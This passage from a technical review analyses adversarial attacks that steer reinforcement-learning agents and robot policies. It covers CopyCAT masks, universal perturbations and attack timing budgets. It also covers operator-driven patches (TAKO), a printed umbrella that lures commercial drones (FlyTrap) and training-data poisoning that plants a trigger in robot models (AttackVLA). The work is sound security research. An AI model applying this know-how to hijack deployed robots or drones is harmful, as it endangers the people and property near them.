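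Universal perturbations may be easier to build for games, because one frame of Space Invaders looks much like another. Tekgul and Marchal tested this with OSFW(U), a simpler method that averages the gradients from several inputs and applies FGSM's sign step to the average, which gives one pattern for all of them. In the games, it was about as effective as UAP-O. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it changed the classifier's output on at most 30% of images, which they compare with 78% for the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Averaging is apparently enough when inputs resemble one another, but varied photographs need a more careful search.

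Masks found by such a search can also work outside games. Hussenot and colleagues report success on 88.44% of ImageNet test images. So the similarity of Atari frames may help the attacker, but it can't fully explain why fixed masks work.

### CopyCAT without the victim's weights

The results on three games come from masks that Hussenot and colleagues optimised on the victim's own network. For the black-box version, they trained four surrogates with the victim's algorithm and optimised the masks on all four together, following the ensemble idea of Liu and colleagues. They made 100 candidate masks for each action, tried them on the victim, and kept the most effective ones. They tested this version on a single game and called the results preliminary.

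Choosing among many candidates can make up for poor transfer. Suppose only 3% of candidates work on the victim, and they succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of 100 works is then 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Candidates built on the same four surrogates tend to fail together, so the real benefit is probably smaller. A good result after selection therefore shows that the attacker can find a mask that works, but it doesn't show that masks generally transfer.

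The attacker also has to select the masks using different situations from those in the final test. If 100 masks each worked half the time and the attacker tried each on 20 frames, the best would typically score 15 or 16 out of 20 by luck, but it would still work only half the time in a new game.

The attacker doesn't have the victim's weights, but it knows the training algorithm, can train four agents on the same task, and can test candidate masks on the victim. It only needs to see which action the victim takes, not its action values. With six actions, 100 candidate masks per action and 100 test frames per mask, testing takes 60,000 queries, which is fairly modest compared with the 800,000 that *SEBA* used to train its generator. An attacker who cannot query the victim would have to choose from each action's 100 masks without testing them, and would lose the benefit of selection.

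Surrogates trained with the victim's algorithm may also be unusually good stand-ins for it. Korkmaz found that agents trained to resist perturbations still have shared sensitive directions, but these lie in different parts of the image from those of ordinary agents. In her earlier study, though, some perturbations from ordinary agents lowered the scores of resistant ones. Lowering a score is easier than producing a chosen action, so an attacker who guesses the training method wrongly could get masks that disrupt the victim without controlling it.

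Tekgul and Marchal planned to extend their universal perturbations to the black-box case by copying the victim's policy and then looking for perturbations that transfer. Such a copy would also suit CopyCAT, although their own attack was untargeted. Later tests of transferred universal perturbations, such as those of Kalra and colleagues on robots, have also measured whether the victim failed, not whether it took an action the attacker chose. The evidence for transferable per-action masks is still essentially one preliminary experiment.

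This weakness is easy to overlook because even the white-box version of CopyCAT needs the victim's network only before the attack. The table compares what several attacks require before and during an attack on an agent that has finished training.

| Attack | Before the attack | At each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted FGSM, white-box | Nothing | A gradient through the victim's network |
| CopyCAT, white-box | The victim's weights and 10,000 observations | The target policy's action and one addition |
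| CopyCAT, black-box | Four surrogates and queries to the victim | The target policy's action and one addition |
| Behavior Imitation Attack | Trial and error on the running victim, and demonstrations | One pass through the attacker's network |

Schott and colleagues note the same split in another attack, the adversarial transformer network. They call it white-box during training, when the attacking network learns from the victim's gradients, and say it works as a black-box method afterwards, when it runs without them. An attacker who can never obtain the victim's weights could not train the network this way.

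The distinction matters less if many victims share the same weights. Someone who buys one robot and extracts its network could prepare masks and use them on every other robot of that model, without access to their software. If the manufacturer retrains the network, the masks may stop working, and the attacker would have to extract the new weights or rely on transfer from the old ones.

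## How fast does the attacker have to be?

Applying a prepared mask takes one addition, so it is faster than computing a perturbation while the victim is running. This speed isn't decisive in the Atari games used to develop these attacks, because the attacker also has time to compute a gradient. Preparation matters more when the victim's network is large or the attacker needs many gradient steps.

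### The time budget

Tekgul and Marchal define the attacker's time budget as the interval between two frames minus the time the victim needs to respond:

T_budget = T_frame − T_response

The attacker intercepts a frame, changes it and passes it on. The victim must then choose an action before the next frame arrives, so the attacker can use only the time the victim doesn't need. An Atari screen refreshes 60 times a second, or every 16.7 ms. In Pong, the attacker had about 16 ms, which means the victim needed less than 1 ms to respond.

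An attacker with a target policy has to do four things in this time: read the frame, work out which action the target policy would take, obtain a perturbation for that action, and insert it. Preparing masks in advance speeds up only the step of obtaining the perturbation. Working out the action requires one pass through the target policy's network, which probably also takes less than 1 ms if that network is as small as the victim's. Reading the frame and inserting the perturbation take almost no time for software that already has the frame in memory, but a device on a camera cable may have to decode and re-encode every image.

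*ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the time an attacker has before seeing the input (offline) from the time after (online). A universal perturbation uses only offline time, while an ordinary attack on a single image uses only online time.

### Universal perturbations against Atari agents

Tekgul and Marchal timed their three universal perturbations: UAP-S (one pattern per position in the stack), UAP-O (one pattern for every frame) and the simpler OSFW(U). Preparing a perturbation took about 5 to 138 seconds, depending on the method, and adding it to a frame took 0.027 ms.

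OSFW, an attack from *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collects gradients from the first frames of an episode, averages them, and adds the resulting pattern to the remaining frames. In Pong, calculating the pattern took more than 5 seconds, or about 300 frames. OSFW(U) removes this delay by doing the same calculation before the game.

In tests on three Atari games, with agents trained by three algorithms, the universal perturbations removed up to 100% of the return with a budget of ε = 0.01. They were less effective against the two simulated walking robots, possibly because lowering the critic's value estimate does not guarantee a worse action.

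These 2021 experiments were white-box and untargeted. Their timing results also apply to per-action masks like CopyCAT's, because adding a mask takes the same time whatever its purpose, but their results on loss of return do not.

### FGSM also fits the budget

In the same Pong tests, FGSM took 1.3 to 2.1 ms per perturbation, roughly a tenth of the 16 ms available, so speed alone is no reason to prefer prepared masks to FGSM against agents of this size. If each further gradient step takes as long as the first, an attacker could fit 7 to 12 steps into that time, which might close much of the gap between one-step FGSM and CopyCAT's masks.

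Another advantage of prepared perturbations is that the attacker doesn't need write access to stored frames, whereas the usual form of FGSM changes the victim's full input. But FGSM can also be limited to the newest frame, as it was in the CopyCAT comparison, so this isn't an advantage over every attack that computes gradients.

The other advantage is that the attacker needs no gradients at run time, so a much simpler device can carry out the attack. That device still has to run the target policy, but it doesn't need a copy of the victim.

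For a black-box attacker, FGSM on a surrogate takes about as long as FGSM on the victim, if the two networks are of similar size. But the attacks whose chosen labels transferred between image classifiers ran for 300 steps. At 1.3 to 2.1 ms per step, that would take about 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, which is at least 24 times the Pong budget. An attacker who needs that many steps therefore has to run them in advance.

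### The price of a fixed perturbation

A universal perturbation is fixed, so it cannot adapt to the input, which can make the attack weaker. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong et al., 2026) attacked self-driving planners that score a fixed list of possible trajectories and follow the highest-scoring one. Computing a new perturbation for each frame reduced the driving score of one planner, DiffusionDrive, by 57.8%, while a universal perturbation reduced it by 41.9%. Against another planner, GTRS-DP, the universal perturbation was slightly stronger, possibly because the per-frame attack stopped after 20 gradient steps.

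Computing each perturbation took one to two seconds on a consumer graphics card. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 to 28 metres in that time, so the stronger attack on DiffusionDrive would need much faster hardware or fewer steps to work on a moving car.

In tests on a physical surgical robot, using a fixed perturbation instead of computing one for each image also weakened the attack more for some policies than for others. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked three policies as the robot removed pieces of foam, which stood in for dead tissue in a wound, from a soft phantom. The attacker had the policies' weights and altered the video. Computing a new perturbation for each image with PGD, the multi-step version of FGSM, reduced the success rate to zero for all three policies. A fixed perturbation reduced it to zero for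 π₀, a large model that also takes language instructions, but ACT and Diffusion Policy still succeeded in six and five out of ten trials, down from nine each on clean images.

Jin and colleagues also tried to push one joint in a chosen direction, and measured the average shift per step as a percentage of the joint's original action. In the foam task, the fixed perturbation produced shifts of 0.2% to 0.7%. PGD, which computes a new perturbation for every image, produced a shift of 0.8% on ACT, but on the other two policies the joint moved slightly the wrong way. PGD made the robot fail at the task in most trials, but it did not reliably steer the joint better than the fixed perturbation.

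*CIVA* (2026) studies agents that plan with a world model, a learned model of how their surroundings change. These agents summarise past observations in an internal memory, so a perturbation can affect later decisions as well as the current one, and its effects can accumulate. The paper's universal baseline applies the same perturbation to every frame, so it cannot adjust to what has accumulated. *CIVA*'s attack searches for perturbations in a small set of directions linked to the agent's estimates of value. Like the universal perturbations for the walking robots, it targets value rather than a chosen action. Comparing the two attacks therefore cannot show how much control an attacker loses by using a fixed mask for each action.

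### Between fixed and fully computed

An attacker can also do most of the computation in advance and adapt the perturbation during the attack. Jin and colleagues trained a small network to produce a perturbation for each image in a single pass, which took 3.6 to 19.7 ms. In the foam task, these perturbations shifted the chosen joint by 1.9% to 4.6% per step, more than either of the other methods did. But the comparison is uneven, because this attack could make larger changes as long as they resembled changes in lighting.

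*ROOM* starts PGD from a pattern prepared in advance, instead of from zero or random noise. To prepare the pattern, the attacker computes many individual perturbations for images of one class and a chosen wrong label, then keeps the one that correlates best with the rest. PGD then needs as little as a twelfth of the usual time to succeed. On ImageNet photographs, the method succeeded 60% of the time at 16 images a second, or about 63 ms per image. That would just fit between the decisions of an agent that acts every 67 ms, if the agent itself responds quickly, but not between the frames of a 60 Hz screen.

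Those tests used white-box attacks on image classifiers. The attacks aimed at a chosen label, but Guesmi and colleagues define success as one minus the classifier's accuracy, which counts any wrong label. The 60% may therefore overstate how often the attacker got the label it wanted. The equivalent attack on an agent would start from a per-action mask and improve it with a few gradient steps, which would again require the victim's weights or a surrogate at run time.

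The table lists the time each attack takes per observation, as measured by Tekgul and Marchal, Jin and colleagues, and Bouzidi and colleagues. They used different hardware, so small differences mean little.

| Attack | Victim | Time per observation |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared perturbation | Atari agents | 0.027 ms |
| Prepared perturbation | Surgical policies | 0.1 ms |
| FGSM | Atari agents | 1.3–2.1 ms |
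| Trained generator | Surgical policies | 3.6–19.7 ms |
| PGD | ACT (surgical) | 84–111 ms |
| PGD | Driving planners | 1–2 s |
| PGD | π₀ and Diffusion Policy (surgical) | 3.1–5.3 s |

A gradient attack takes longer when the victim's network is larger, whereas adding a prepared perturbation takes about the same time for any network. Even a tenth of the PGD time for Diffusion Policy would be about half a second. The finding that gradients are fast enough therefore applies to small Atari networks, but not necessarily to the larger models that now control robots.

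### When the perturbation arrives late

Delays can go unnoticed in Atari experiments because an emulator can wait for both the attacker and the victim, but a physical robot keeps moving. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot that chooses an action ten times a second. An image takes about 30 ms to reach the computer, processing takes 5 ms, and the policy network takes another 5 ms. If the whole 40 ms counts as response time, the formula gives an attacker 60 ms per frame.

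The attacker may have less time than that in practice. When the researchers raised the network's delay from 5 to 60 ms, the robot's movements became jittery and its performance dropped substantially. An attacker who held every image for 55 ms would probably cause the same problems, even without altering the images. This would help an attacker who wants the robot to fail, but hinder one who wants it to follow another policy.

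At each step, this robot's policy uses the most recent observation available from each sensor, so it doesn't wait for late images either. If the attacker holds an image for too long, the policy acts on an older one, which still carries the mask for an earlier action. If the attacker now wants a different action, the robot does the wrong thing.

Delays can also reveal the attack. Jin and colleagues showed recordings of the surgical robot to nine students and asked them to press a key when they noticed something abnormal. The students noticed PGD sooner, after 1.8 seconds on average compared with 6.3 seconds for the fixed perturbation, because PGD visibly slowed the video.

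An attacker who cannot hold frames, such as one who watches through a separate camera and projects light onto the scene, always acts on slightly old information. Suppose the target policy changes its action every five decisions on average and every mask works perfectly. If the attacker is one decision late, the victim takes an outdated action at one decision in five, and the action-match rate is 80%. Computing the perturbation faster would not help if the delay comes from the camera. The attacker would have to predict the next situation and choose a mask for it.

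A universal mask can be used as the frame changes, because it is meant to work on any frame. Perturbations computed for one frame can also be reusable. In 2017, Kos and Song attacked a Pong agent with untargeted FGSM, recomputing the perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in between. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. An attacker with a target policy could not do exactly the same, because a perturbation for "left" is no use once the wanted action is "right". But they might be able to keep a recent perturbation for each action and refresh the set as time allowed.

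### When the attacker misses frames

Kos and Song also tried perturbing only every tenth frame and leaving the others clean, which was not very effective. In that game, having some perturbation on every frame mattered more than having a new one. Perturbing only the frames on which the agent's value estimate was high did much more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, with about the same number of perturbations per episode (120 instead of 125).

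In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested missed frames on agents with world models in simulated control tasks. The attacks were white-box and untargeted. The table gives results for one agent, R2-Dreamer, averaged over the study's five kinds of attack. The scores combine several perturbation strengths, and 1 is the highest possible score.

| Frames perturbed | Score under attack | Score with random noise |
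|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Every second frame | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.95 | 0.96 |

An attacker who perturbed every second frame still did considerable damage, but one who perturbed every fourth did little more damage than random noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that enough clean observations partly correct the agent's memory. They also found that attacking the first half of an episode generally did more harm than attacking the second, perhaps because early errors persist in memory. Schott and colleagues' claim that the immediate effect of a perturbed observation is confined to a single decision is too simple for agents with memory.

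The number of frames an attacker can miss also depends on the kind of perturbation. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to create false observations that significantly reduced the agent's reward even when few frames were attacked. One of the two diffusion models tested was too slow for a real-time attack, but the faster one did similar damage.

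Missed frames are a more direct problem for an attacker who wants to impose a target policy. At each decision the attacker misses, the victim follows its own policy, which agrees with the target only some of the time. If the attacker reaches a share p of the decisions, the masks work at a rate m, and the two policies agree without an attack at a rate b, the expected action-match rate is

p·m + (1 − p)·b

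This assumes that the missed decisions are typical ones and ignores any effect of earlier perturbations. With p = 0.5, m = 0.99 and b = 0.4, the match rate is about 70%. Reaching half the decisions may be enough to make an agent lose, but here the agent still deviates from the attacker's policy at about three decisions in ten.

### Faster and slower control loops

If the victim's response time is negligible, FGSM, which takes 1.3 to 2.1 ms, becomes too slow at between about 480 and 770 observations a second. Few cameras run that fast, but a controller that reads other sensors might. At such speeds the attacker would still have time to apply a perturbation prepared in advance, but might not have time to run the target policy.

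A slower control loop gives the attacker more time per decision, but it can also make it harder to perturb the frame the policy uses. Many recent robot policies output an action chunk, a sequence of actions computed from one observation. *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) describes the timing. If the robot carries out e actions from each chunk and a new chunk takes d control steps to compute, every action is based on an observation between d and d + e steps old. With 50 control steps a second, d = 3 and e = 10, the robot uses one observation every 200 ms and may act on one that is 260 ms old.

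An attacker who perturbs that one observation can influence the next ten actions. If they miss it, they can't influence the agent until the next chunk, even if they change every frame in between. Masks are also harder to prepare, because each one now has to produce a sequence of ten actions. With five possible actions at each step, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, sequences.

Much coarser commands may be enough if the attacker only wants the robot to reach a place. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) prepared four patches, one each for pushing the average of a whole action sequence forward, backward, left and right. A human operator watched the robot and held down a key to insert the matching patch into its camera images. Operators reached their own targets in all 40 trials on each of four tasks, one of which used a physical wheeled robot. Preparing the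 patches required the victim's weights, and each patch covered a quarter of the image.

In the simulated indoor task, the patches shifted the robot's planned movement in the intended direction on only 66% to 70% of recorded observations. The operators still succeeded every time because, for this kind of goal, they could see where the robot was going and correct it quickly enough.

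## When do forced actions add up to control of behaviour?

An attacker can force most of a victim's actions and still not get the behaviour they wanted. Hussenot and colleagues found this when they varied the strength of the CopyCAT masks. At one setting, the victim (a DQN) matched Rainbow's choice of action 85% of the time, yet its score never reached Rainbow's. Stronger masks raised the match rate above 99%, and the score reached Rainbow's. Targeted FGSM had lower match rates and never raised the score to Rainbow's level in any of the three games. Hussenot and colleagues suspect that below some minimum match rate, the victim no longer behaves like the attacker's policy.

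A match rate of 85% may be too low partly because it includes steps where the two agents would choose the same action anyway. Rainbow's better play comes entirely from the steps where they disagree. Suppose the DQN and Rainbow would agree at 40% of steps without any attack, and the masks never disrupt this agreement. At a match rate of 85%, the attack then fails at 15 of every 60 steps where the agents disagree, or one in four. At 99%, it fails at only one in 60.

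The attack works even when the agents are unlike each other. Hussenot and colleagues also made an untrained DQN with random weights follow Rainbow's policy. FGSM did this at least as well as the masks, so the untrained network was easier to attack than the trained one.

### From single steps to whole episodes

If each action independently has probability m of matching the target policy's, the chance that n actions in a row all match is mⁿ. For 100 actions, that chance is about 37% when m is 99%, and about one in ten million when m is 85%.

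This makes control look harder than it is, because a behaviour can usually continue despite some wrong actions. In a two-minute game, a victim with a match rate of 99% takes about 18 wrong actions out of 1,800, and the attacked DQNs still scored similarly to Rainbow. Rainbow itself never had perfect control, because the emulator in those tests sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the new one. Rainbow chooses each action based on the current screen, even when a mistake led to it.

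Research on imitation learning gives a more useful calculation. An attacked victim is in effect an imperfect copy of the target policy, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analysed how the mistakes of such copies add up. They had learners in mind and not attacks, but the mathematics doesn't depend on why the copy is imperfect. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for every step spent off course. If the copy errs with probability ε in the situations that the original policy gets into, the extra cost can be as high as

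T²ε

because one mistake may lead to an unfamiliar situation in which all the later actions are wrong too. The bound is much better if ε is the error rate in the situations that the copy itself gets into, and if a single wrong action costs at most u when the original policy takes every action after it. The extra cost is then at most

uTε

u is small if the original policy can recover within a few steps, but otherwise it may be as large as the number of steps left in the episode.

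For an episode of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the first bound is 100, which guarantees nothing because the total cost cannot exceed 100. With u = 3, the second bound is 3. An error rate of 15% raises the second bound to 45, so a copy that matches 85% of actions could be off course for almost half the episode, even though it can recover from any single mistake. This fits what happened to the DQN, although nobody has measured u for these games.

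The two bounds also show why it matters where the match rate is measured. Hussenot and colleagues measured theirs in the situations the victim reached under attack. A rate measured on recordings of some other policy's play gives a much weaker guarantee.

Ross and colleagues cite an extreme case in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous prediction. If that prediction was right, the next is wrong with probability ε. If it was wrong and there are only two possible items, the program stays wrong until another mistake cancels the first. Their formula gives an average of about 29 mistakes in 100 steps when ε is 1%, and about 49 when it is 15%, which is as bad as guessing. An attacked agent would behave like this if one missed turn put it on a parallel road where every later turn was also wrong.

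The problem can be worse for robots because their actions are usually continuous, so a forced action is always slightly off, even when it counts as a success. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that in some ordinary-looking control problems, small imitation errors grow exponentially with the length of the task. This is a worst case, and many robots correct small deviations by themselves. According to *RaC* (2025), which trains robots on examples of recovering from mistakes as well as examples of doing the task, a robot that can go back and try again takes longer but makes fewer lasting errors. An attacker who is in no hurry can likewise spend extra steps correcting errors.

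### Misses that cannot be undone

The formula mⁿ can also make control look easier than it is. It assumes that misses are independent across steps, but a real mask may fail in the same situation every time. Suppose a route has 100 steps, and one of them is a fork where the victim strongly prefers the road the attacker doesn't want. If a mask works everywhere except at the fork, its match rate is 99% and the formula predicts that the attack will succeed 37% of the time, but it never succeeds.

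The size of an action error is also a poor guide to its consequences. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated robot arm whose policy takes camera images and a written instruction as input. They covered about 5% of each image with an adversarial patch, removed it after a while, and checked whether the robot could still finish its task in the remaining time. For comparison, they added errors of the same size directly to the actions of an unattacked robot, either in a new random direction each time or always in the same direction. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot still finished. A chunk is eight actions, or 0.4 seconds, and chunks are counted from when the patch first has a clear effect on the actions.

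| Chunks before removal | Adversarial patch | Same-size errors, random directions | Same-size errors, fixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.9% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| 1 | 70.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 5 | 36.2% | 89.9% | 87.0% |

After two seconds, the patch had ruined nearly two thirds of the episodes, while equally large errors of other kinds had ruined at most about one in eight. An attack with a small average action error can therefore do great harm. Wu and colleagues could not explain why the patch's errors were so much worse. In their tests, "irreversible" may mean only that the robot could not recover within the time limit, since no object left the workspace and every failed robot ran out of time. More of them might have finished with a longer limit.

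These results concern damage, because the patch was not meant to produce any particular behaviour. But timing also matters to an attacker with a target policy. If the victim takes a wrong turn and the attacker needs several seconds to bring it back, the attacker can no longer produce a behaviour that depends on timing, such as blocking a crossing just as an ambulance arrives.

Timing also explains one of the widest gaps between fooling a network and changing what a machine does. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested stop signs that earlier studies had altered to hide them from object detectors. The most effective one went undetected 71.2% of the time. But in simulations of a complete driving system, with a tracker, a planner and brakes, no car ran the stop sign in any test at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

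A car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to brake. The altered signs mostly worked from further away than that, and the tracker always picked up the sign before the car had to brake. The 71.2% figure also overstates the effect of altering the signs. The same detector missed an unaltered sign about 66% of the time, averaged over the detection rates that Wang, Luo and colleagues list for each distance, because it recognised none from more than 20 metres away. When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance and the size at which the sign appears to the camera, the rate of violations rose by around 70%. The tests used detectors from 2023 and earlier, and the attacks aimed to cause a single mistake rather than impose a chosen policy. Still, the results show how a high success rate per frame can leave behaviour unchanged if the successes come at the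 wrong moments.

### Steering towards a single state

Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack of 2017, an early example, steers an agent to one chosen state. The attacker makes a new plan after every step, so the attack can recover when the agent doesn't take the intended action. It succeeded more than 70% of the time. An attacker with a fixed plan of 40 actions, all of them necessary, would need a match rate of 99.1% per step to do as well, since 0.991⁴⁰ ≈ 0.70. Replanning lets the attacker succeed with less reliable perturbations.

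Hussenot and colleagues point out that Lin and colleagues' attacker needs to read and write the victim's internal state, and that its method of computing each perturbation is generally too slow for real time. They also object that the attack aims at only one "dangerous state". It can lead a car into an obstacle, but it doesn't specify how the car should behave over a longer period.

### Learning a whole behaviour

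In 2021, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues replaced the planner with a trained policy (*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Their attacker first trains a "deceptive policy" in the victim's environment with the reward's sign reversed, so it learns to do as badly as possible. At every step of the attack, the attacker then uses PGD to search for a perturbation that brings the victim's action probabilities close to those of the deceptive policy.

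They use a small grid world to explain why pushing the victim away from its preferred action at every step isn't enough. The routes to the best and worst endings pass through the same square, and both continue right from there. An attack that always opposes the victim would stop it from moving right, and so keep it from the worst ending. An attacker with a target policy lets the victim make that move.

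The table gives the average scores of DQN agents over five episodes.

| Game | No attack | Random noise | Deceptive policy, FGSM | Deceptive policy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 9,402 | 7,380 | 194 | 14 |
| Space Invaders | 509 | 217 | 47 | 0 |
| BeamRider | 2,252 | 976 | 308 | 7 |

PGD took ten gradient steps where FGSM took one, and the scores fell from low to almost zero. Against an agent trained with another algorithm, A2C, however, FGSM did better in Qbert. A score of zero in every episode of Space Invaders is better evidence of control than most low scores, because an agent that fires at random occasionally hits something. In a simulated walking task, the attack made the robot move in the opposite direction, which pushed the reward below zero. Qiaoben and colleagues did not report how often the victim's actions matched the deceptive policy's, so their results can't be compared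 directly with CopyCAT's 85% and 99%.

Their guarantee has the same form as the more pessimistic bound of Ross and colleagues. It limits how far the victim's total reward can stay above the deceptive policy's, and one of its terms is proportional to

√β₀ / (1 − γ)²

where β₀ measures the mismatch between the two policies in the state where it is largest, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, rewards matter for roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps, and the formula multiplies the mismatch by the square of that, 10,000. A single state in which the victim resists is enough to make the guarantee worthless, even if the victim never goes there.

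This attacker needs access to the environment to train the deceptive policy, and it needs the victim's gradients at every step. Reversing the reward also produces only one target behaviour, which is to perform badly. RAT, the December 2024 method by Bai and colleagues, can target more specific behaviours because it trains its target policy on people's comparisons of short recordings. It also adjusts the weight of each situation while the perturbing network learns, which partly addresses the problem that some matches matter more than others. In simulated robot tasks, RAT was better than earlier attacks at producing the behaviour people asked for.

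RAT needs the comparisons, an environment to practise in, and a way to reduce the difference between the victim's action and the target's. The direct way to reduce that difference is to follow the gradient back through the victim, which requires white-box access.

The Behavior Imitation Attack of Yamabe and colleagues learns by trial and error on the running victim, so it needs no such gradient. (They first called their paper *Behavior-Targeted Attack on Reinforcement Learning with Limited Access to Victim's Policy*.) It also deals more directly with the gap between actions and behaviour. The attacker maximises the total reward for resembling demonstrations of the target behaviour, so it can accept a poor match now if that leads to better matches later.

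Suppose the victim never turns left at one junction, whatever false state it receives. An attacker that matches the target policy step by step will keep trying to force a left turn there and always fail. An attacker trained against this victim can learn to send it straight on and then left at the next junction, if that route resembles the demonstrations more closely than any alternative. A target policy trained without the victim never learns this, because every action it chose in training was carried out.

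The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the attack under another name, SAIA, and reports tests in simulated driving and in Meta-World, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm. Without access to the victim's policy, the attack succeeded more often than the comparison methods on most of the tasks, and random perturbations were much less successful.

### A human operator who corrects the misses

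In November 2025, *AttackVLA*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues, compared the existing attacks on newer robot policies that follow written instructions. Almost all of them made the robot fail or freeze, and the paper described attacks that make it carry out a long sequence of chosen actions as "largely unexplored". Li, Zhao and colleagues built one, but it requires the attacker to poison 4% of the victim's training data. The robot then learns to perform the attacker's sequence whenever it sees a certain object and reads a certain word.

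Even with the behaviour in the victim's own weights, longer sequences were harder. On one robot policy, OpenVLA, the attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time on three sets of tasks but only 19.2% of the time on LIBERO-10, which contains the longest tasks. Part of that drop comes from OpenVLA's own limited skill, which also limits what an attacker can make it do. Wu and colleagues found that it completes only 54% of these long tasks when nobody attacks it. The pattern did not hold for another policy, π₀-fast, on which the attack did worst on one of the sets of shorter tasks.

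In TAKO, a June 2026 attack by Yin and colleagues, a human operator decides when to apply each of four directional patches. The attack does not alter the training data. The operators succeeded in 40 of 40 trials on each task, whereas trying to make the victim match a target policy directly succeeded in 0 of 40. Forty successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate of about 93%, but sampling error cannot explain a difference this large.

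The individual patches were much less reliable than the operators. On recorded observations, they pushed the movement in the intended direction 66% to 100% of the time, depending on the task and the direction. An operator can still succeed every time with a patch that works 66% of the time by issuing more commands. Suppose each command moves the robot one step the right way with probability 0.66 and one step the wrong way otherwise. The robot then advances 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 steps per command on average, so a target 16 steps away takes about 50 commands instead of 16.

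If an attacker sends those 50 commands without watching the robot, it will travel the right distance on average, but a typical run will miss by nearly seven steps. After 200 commands the typical miss is about 13 steps, because random errors keep adding up. An attacker who watches can keep sending the command until the robot arrives, and turn it around if it goes too far. The patches then determine how long the trip takes, but the final error is only about a step on a route of any length, because the attacker corrects the robot's position along the way.

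Two differences between the tasks help explain why 66% was enough here when 85% was not enough for CopyCAT. The first is how much harm a mistake does. CopyCAT corrects mistakes too, since its target policy looks at the current frame before every decision, but a ship in Space Invaders that fails to dodge a shot loses a life, whereas a robot that briefly rolls the wrong way can roll back. The second is the standard of success. Yin and colleagues' operators had to reach a place, by any route, while CopyCAT had to reproduce the score of a stronger player, which takes good play throughout the game.

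The operator can also notice when a command isn't working and try something else. If the "left" patch fails in front of a certain wall, the operator can back up and try again from a different angle. Rainbow, by contrast, would keep choosing "left" as long as the situation on the screen called for it. The operator learns during the attack how this victim responds, while the attacker of Yamabe and colleagues learns this in advance.

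A human operator reacts slowly, so the method suits a robot moving at walking pace through a space where mistakes do little harm, but it would not suit a game with 15 decisions a second or a car in traffic. A program would be faster than the operator, but it would also need to track the robot's actual position and change its commands when the victim doesn't respond.

TAKO also assumes a powerful attacker. The attacker needs the victim's weights, and the patches must cover 25% of the image, so anyone looking at the camera feed would notice them at once. Even in the task with the physical robot, the attacker inserts the patches digitally into the camera stream, and no patch was ever printed or placed in front of the camera. The results therefore show that a few unreliable commands can add up to control, but leave open whether an attacker outside the robot could give those commands.

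### Steering with objects the camera can see

*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld et al., 2023) tests part of that question on a small multirotor, a drone with several propellers, that was meant to follow a person. A neural network estimates the person's position from the camera image, and the drone moves accordingly. The attacker prints patches that make the network estimate a false position and mounts them on a second drone, which can carry them to the right place in the victim's view. In flights with two real drones, the attacking drone drew the victim away from the person.

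As in TAKO, the attacker has a small set of patches that each produce a known movement, and chooses among them while the victim is moving. Hanfeld and colleagues used a program instead of a human operator, and printed patches instead of digital ones. They could do this partly because their victim is simpler. Its network only estimates a person's position, and ordinary control software turns that estimate into movement, so an attacker who can fake the position knows where the drone will fly. A policy that turns images directly into actions has no such intermediate estimate to fake. Their attack also relied on access to the network's weights.

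*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) uses only an umbrella with a printed pattern to draw a camera drone closer. Drones that follow a person keep their distance using the size of the box that their tracking software draws around that person. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer, because a smaller box normally means that the person is moving away. When the attacker opens the umbrella, its pattern makes the tracker draw too small a box. The umbrella looks larger as the drone approaches, so Xie and colleagues designed the pattern to keep working at shorter and shorter distances. Otherwise the drone would stop after the first few metres.

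In physical tests on drones whose tracking model the attacker knew, the umbrella pulled the drone close enough to be caught, crashed or attacked in other ways every time. It also led to captures or crashes in tests on three commercial drones (two from DJI and a HoverAir X1) without access to their software. So a printed object can produce sustained behaviour in the real world, even in a black-box setting.

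The umbrella can only draw the drone closer, and it does this through the drone's own distance control. No one has to correct the drone's course, because any movement towards the umbrella serves the attacker's goal. An attacker who wanted the drone to fly a particular route would need more patterns and a way to switch between them, as Hanfeld and colleagues had, and would have to find patterns that work on a tracker whose weights they don't know.

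## Do these attacks carry over to agents built on large vision-language models?

These attacks carry over to agents built on large vision-language models if the attacker has the victim's weights. By October 2026, a single fixed perturbation could make a robot carry out a task the attacker chose when its user had asked for a different one. Attackers without the weights have made such robots fail, but a perturbation built on one robot model has rarely made another do what the attacker wanted. Agents that read screens are more vulnerable to transferred perturbations, because an attacker can influence them by changing what a picture seems to show.

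### How a vision-language-action model controls a robot

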